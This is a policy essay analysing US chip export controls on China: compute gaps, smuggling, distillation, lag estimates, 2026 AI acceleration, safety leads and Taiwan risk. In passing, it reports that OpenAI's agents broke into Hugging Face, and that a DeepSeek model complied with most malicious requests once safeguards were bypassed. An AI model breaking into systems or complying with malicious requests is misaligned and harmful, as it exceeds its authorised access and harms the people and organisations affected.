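The size of the compute gap is just as uncertain. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million. That is about three times as many, but American chips are also more powerful on average. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study estimating that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China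 if Washington tightens its restrictions.

| Compute ratio | Lag at 7.5-fold growth | Lag at 15-fold growth | Lag at 30-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (CSIS, counting chips) | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 5 (illustration) | 10 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 7.2 (Epoch AI, counting computing power) | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 11 (Anthropic, with tighter controls) | 14 months | 11 months | 8 months |

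The lead in time grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so long leads require very large ratios. If compute grows fifteenfold a year, doubling the ratio from five to ten adds only three months. Anthropic hopes that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With compute alone, a 12-month lead would require a ratio of 15 and a 24-month lead a ratio of 225, so most of a two-year lead would have to come from something else.

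The formula also helps separate the effect of the controls from that of lower spending. In *Why America Wins*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also says these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. Together, the lower spending and higher price produce a 6.4-fold gap in compute (4 × 1.6) and a lag of about eight months. The higher price accounts for only two of those months. This probably underestimates the controls' effect, because some Chinese companies had money for chips that they could not buy.

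Selling China older chips has a similarly small effect if it can buy enough of them. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a reported plan to sell chips about 18 months behind the best, and objects that this does not protect the American advantage in total compute. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Chips 18 months old would therefore deliver about 55% as much performance per dollar as the best chips. At equal spending, that difference is worth less than three months.

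### What the formula leaves out

National compute totals are a poor guide to any one laboratory's position. AI Futures Project notes that the United States and China both divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses, and it expects China to be only three to six months behind even if the United States has five times the compute. A laboratory that gets an unusually large share of a small national stock can come closer to the frontier than the national ratio suggests.

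The formula also treats the two laboratories as equally efficient. DeepSeek's founder estimated in 2024 that Chinese teams needed about four times as much compute for the same result. If that were still true, a fivefold gap in chips would be a twentyfold gap in effective compute, and the lag would be 13 months instead of seven.

Copying reduces a chip control's effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, including post-training, fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. If a Chinese laboratory improved at that rate and its compute grew fivefold a year, it would close a fivefold compute gap in 3.4 to 4.4 months. The estimate uses the most efficient models of each period, so an ordinary laboratory would probably take longer.

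Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying theirs or training on their models' output. It argues that invention is unlikely to favour the laboratory with less compute, because testing ideas takes compute and a rival with more can run more tests. Methods also leak in both directions. Even a laboratory that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

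Distillation is the most promising of these routes. Epoch AI roughly guesses that it reduces the compute a laboratory needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. If the factor were three, a tenfold compute gap would effectively shrink to 3.3-fold, and the lag would fall from ten months to about five. The savings are larger on narrow tests than on broad ones, and small models learn less of what the large model can do. The method also depends on American companies selling access to their best models.

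Epoch AI puts the measured gap at seven months on average, which is about what the formula gives for a fivefold ratio. This match is weak support for the formula, because it omits several large effects that happen to act in opposite directions.

### How long the controls took to work

Before Washington can close a gap in its rules, it has to notice the gap, agree on a remedy and often persuade allies. Meanwhile, Chinese buyers who expect the remedy stock up, and chips that have already arrived keep working after it takes effect. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticizes officials for taking months to act despite warnings, so that chips well suited to running models kept reaching China. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough.

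A stockpile of chips loses value fastest for training frontier models. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a stockpile just large enough for one when a ban begins can supply only a fifth of the computing power needed a year later, and 4% after two years. The chips remain useful for smaller models and for serving users. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s about a year after BIS banned their sale.

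China's delays are longer when it has to build something. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Chip factories are harder, and CNAS (2026) finds that even established manufacturers hesitate to expand because of long lead times, high costs and memories of past gluts. A Chinese company that can't buy the best chipmaking machines has to develop those as well.

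| American control | Date | Time until it could bind | Time until a way round or a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, through Dutch licensing | 2019 | None; ASML had shipped none to China | About three years to 7-nanometre chips without EUV; no Chinese machine in production |
| First chip limits | October 2022 | A year, until BIS also caught the A800 and H800 | One month (A800) |
| Chipmaking equipment | October 2022 | Up to 15 months, when the last permitted Dutch deliveries ended | Chinese etching and deposition tools already in use; no substitute for ASML's machines after four years |
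| Tighter chip limits | October 2023 | About a year for training, while H800s remained competitive | Three weeks (H20, mainly for running models); renting abroad was already legal |
| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | About 21 months, judging by Huawei's prices | No Chinese production in volume after two years |
| Licence for the H20 | April 2025 | None | Three months, when Washington changed its mind |
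| Rented computing | November 2026 | Three days for new chips, 90 for existing customers | Not yet known |

Nvidia could design around a chip limit in weeks, because it only had to change a product it already made. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for lithography or stacked memory. How well chip limits work therefore depends on how well BIS keeps them up to date, while controls on equipment and memory take longer to have an effect but last longer. The memory control took almost two years to cause a visible shortage, but it now limits how many AI chips Huawei can finish.

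These times are approximate. The world memory shortage also raised Huawei's prices, and a control can impose costs before it becomes the main constraint.

### The argument from a short horizon

If AI becomes decisive within a few years, a chip control has to hold only until then. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips by then, and thought only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting them too. Because such AI could help build better AI, he argued, even a temporary lead might become lasting.

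He also answered the objection that efficient models like DeepSeek's make chips less important. He argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on training a better model, because better models are worth so much. The number of chips therefore matters as much as before. He guessed at the time that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

The claim about quantity has proved more accurate than the one about smuggling. Amodei thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At an assumed $30,000 each, the median would be worth about $20 billion. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's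 compute, implying a total of about two million H100 equivalents.

No Chinese laboratory has millions of chips in one place, though. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of about 105,000 H100s, which is 7% of the 1.5 million at the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If decisive AI requires a single enormous cluster, the controls have been more effective than they appear from the national totals.

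The date is the weakest step in the argument. In 2025 Anthropic told the government that the window for export controls was "now—not later". In May 2026 it described 2026 as the likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, with transformative systems expected by 2028. The forecasts don't contradict each other, and 2027 isn't over. But if the decisive moment is always a year or two away, the argument always supports the same policy, and a government that follows it for a decade will also face the drawbacks of controls for a decade. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour the policy, because it competes with Chinese developers.

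### The argument from a long horizon

Over ten years, the disadvantages of controls can accumulate. Chinese toolmakers and chip designers gain customers who would otherwise have bought American or Dutch products. American companies lose revenue that could have paid for research, and foreign buyers learn to keep a supplier that American controls don't cover. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the consultancy Rhodium Group, lists among the "loaded assumptions" of American policy the beliefs that controls will throttle Chinese chip production and confine Chinese AI to its home market. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but concludes that they can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts.

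An early gain from chip controls can turn into a later loss, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without controls, China would keep buying American chips and the United States would keep three times as much compute as China. With controls, the ratio jumps to ten, but Chinese chipmakers, now protected from Nvidia, then expand 25% a year faster than American supply. Effective compute grows fifteenfold a year in both cases.

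| Years after the control binds | Compute ratio with controls | Chinese lag with controls | Chinese lag without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.2 months | 4.9 months |
| 2 | 6.4 | 8.2 months | 4.9 months |
| 5 | 3.3 | 5.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.3 months | 4.9 months |

The control helps the United States if decisive AI arrives within about 5.4 years, the point at which 10 ÷ 1.25ᵗ = 3, and harms it if decisive AI arrives later. A government that can't know the date has to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Suppose the only possible dates are year two, when the control adds just over three months to the lead, and year ten, when it shortens the lead by about four and a half months. The control is then worth having only if the probability of the earlier date is above about 58%.

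The result depends almost entirely on the 25%. If Chinese supply grew only 10% a year faster than American supply, the balance would take more than twelve years to turn, and it would never turn if Chinese supply grew more slowly than American supply. The example also assumes that China would have stayed content to buy American chips, but Beijing was subsidising its own industry long before 2022, so some of the later loss would have happened without controls.

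The second phase has not begun yet. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names restrictions on chipmaking equipment as one cause of Huawei's low output. Limits on finished chips give Chinese manufacturers a protected market, but limits on equipment make it hard for them to supply it. The long-horizon argument is therefore stronger against chip limits alone than against chip and equipment controls together.

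Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less certain about the longer run. A Chinese breakthrough in lithography or memory would start the second phase quickly, because customers are already waiting.

### How fast AI advanced in 2026

Recent evidence favours the shorter horizon. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any later training, predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

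The forum writer gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the line's steepness comes from that backlog of research, and the line should flatten when the backlog runs out. The data can't yet rule this out, because the steep part covers less than a year.

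Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning and reasoning, which pretraining loss does not capture. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about reinforcement learning and publishes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time.

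Broader measures show a smaller but earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around that time on three of four measures. The exception was a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

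The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR investigators' finding that capabilities there advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators attributed most of the continuing speed to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check that judgement, because METR's public report omits the reasons for it and most of the evidence the investigators found informative.

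Faster AI progress can make a chip control more or less valuable. It brings the decisive moment closer, before Chinese factories can catch up, but it also shortens the lag that a given compute gap produces. Doubling the pace turns fifteenfold annual growth into 225-fold growth (15²). If Chinese laboratories sped up just as much, a fivefold compute gap would put them 3.6 months behind instead of seven.

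### Whether a small lead grows by itself

However, Chinese laboratories may not speed up as much. Anthropic argues that laboratories need compute to discover better methods as well as to use them, so an advantage in chips leads to better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research, the laboratory with the best model and the most chips can run the most capable AI researchers.

A Chinese laboratory with equally good AI researchers could still progress more slowly if it had too few chips to test their ideas. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve about two to three times faster than before to double the overall pace of progress on their own, because capabilities also depend on training compute. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, research labour would have to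 speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.

How much the lead grows depends on when the follower speeds up. Take the fivefold gap again, with a lag of seven months, and let the American laboratory double its pace:

- If the Chinese laboratory never speeds up, its lag grows from seven months to 19 within a year.
- If it speeds up equally once it reaches the level at which its rival did, the lag stays at seven months. But each month now contains twice as much progress, so the gap in effective compute grows from fivefold to twenty-fivefold.

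The second case is easy to overlook when comparing release dates, because China would look exactly as far behind as before even though the capability gap between the two countries' models had become much larger.

Several things could stop a lead from growing. Cotra herself stresses that ideas get harder to find, so research labour has to keep speeding up to hold the new pace. Chinese laboratories can copy published methods and learn from released models, and those models may also help them do research. The American laboratory may also choose to slow down. Published measurements of the Chinese lag don't show whether the lead is growing. The American government's estimate of eight months dates from the spring of 2026, before the sharp acceleration, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) places in roughly the summer of that year.

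### The frontier or use across the economy

A country could also win by using slightly worse AI more widely. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that the United States and China appear to have different goals. American companies want the most capable system at almost any cost, while Chinese companies want the most users and give away models that are good enough for many purposes. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same commission, describes how free models attract users, whose improvements then attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

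This view has some historical support. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it first. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 largely by training many ordinary engineers, although Germany led in much of the new chemical industry. But no earlier technology could do the research for its own successor. If AI can, being at the frontier may matter more than it did for electricity or machine tools.

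Chip controls also affect how widely models are used, because every answer a model gives takes compute. Within China, companies that lack chips have to ration their services. Abroad, users of an open model run it on their own chips, which may be American, so the controls do little to limit its spread. Chinese companies have not yet made much money from the spread of their models. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, which leaves them less to spend on the next generation of models.

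Anthropic ranks capability as the most important form of competition but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. If China did so, a control that kept its laboratories a few months behind would matter less than how quickly American hospitals, factories and government offices adopted the better American models.

### A lead as time for safety

A laboratory that is well ahead can pause to test a dangerous model without losing its lead. Anthropic argues that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models sooner and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also doubts that Chinese laboratories would be as careful if they were ahead. It cites a government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

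A problem for this argument is that the lead may be too short. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger. At fifteenfold annual growth, a fivefold advantage in compute gives a lead of seven months, and an elevenfold advantage gives eleven. The United States could use that whole lead to slow down and still fall short of a year, unless China slowed down too.

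American companies also have to be willing to use the country's lead to slow down. They compete with each other as well as with China, and a company that pauses alone will lose ground to its American rivals first. Amodei's plan therefore includes coordination among companies in democratic countries, though he says some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He wrote the plan after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. That accident happened when no Chinese model was level with the frontier, so a national lead evidently doesn't make companies careful by itself.

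This argument is in some tension with the one for a lasting advantage. China catches up during any month spent on safety tests, so the same lead can't both provide time for testing and grow into permanent superiority. Controls can reduce the ground lost during a pause, but a government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason not to allow one.

### Racing and Taiwan

Critics fear that the controls make the United States and China hurry to build advanced AI. If Washington believes that its advantage will expire when Chinese factories catch up, it has a reason to build decisive AI before then. Beijing may read the controls as an attempt to hold China back permanently and spend more on catching up. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry condemned Amodei's September essay, which proposed slowing AI down and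 also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment.

The data offer little support for the claim that chip controls made the United States race harder. The compute used for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, two years before the first chip limits, and Epoch AI describes the whole period as one trend. Competition between American companies would be enough to explain that growth. It is more plausible that the controls made China more determined to race, since the state spent more on chips after 2022, but the chip shortage may also have left China less able to do so by slowing the laboratories that Beijing wants to speed up.

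Chip controls may also give China less reason to avoid a war over Taiwan. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips there, and China would lose less from a war that stopped production if it already couldn't buy those chips. If Beijing also came to believe that American AI was about to become decisive, stopping TSMC would be one way to slow American progress. A war would probably hurt American AI development more than Chinese, because Huawei now relies on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC for its processors.

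AI chips are only a small part of what China would lose if Taiwan's factories stopped, however. Epoch AI traced chips through the Chinese and US economies and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in semiconductor supply, because its factories put imported chips into so many other products. The controls don't restrict most of that trade, so China still has a strong economic reason to keep Taiwan's factories running. Beijing's claim to the island is also decades older than the chip industry, and no public evidence shows that the controls have changed its military plans. The risk would grow if Washington extended the controls to ordinary chips, or if China learned to make enough of those itself.
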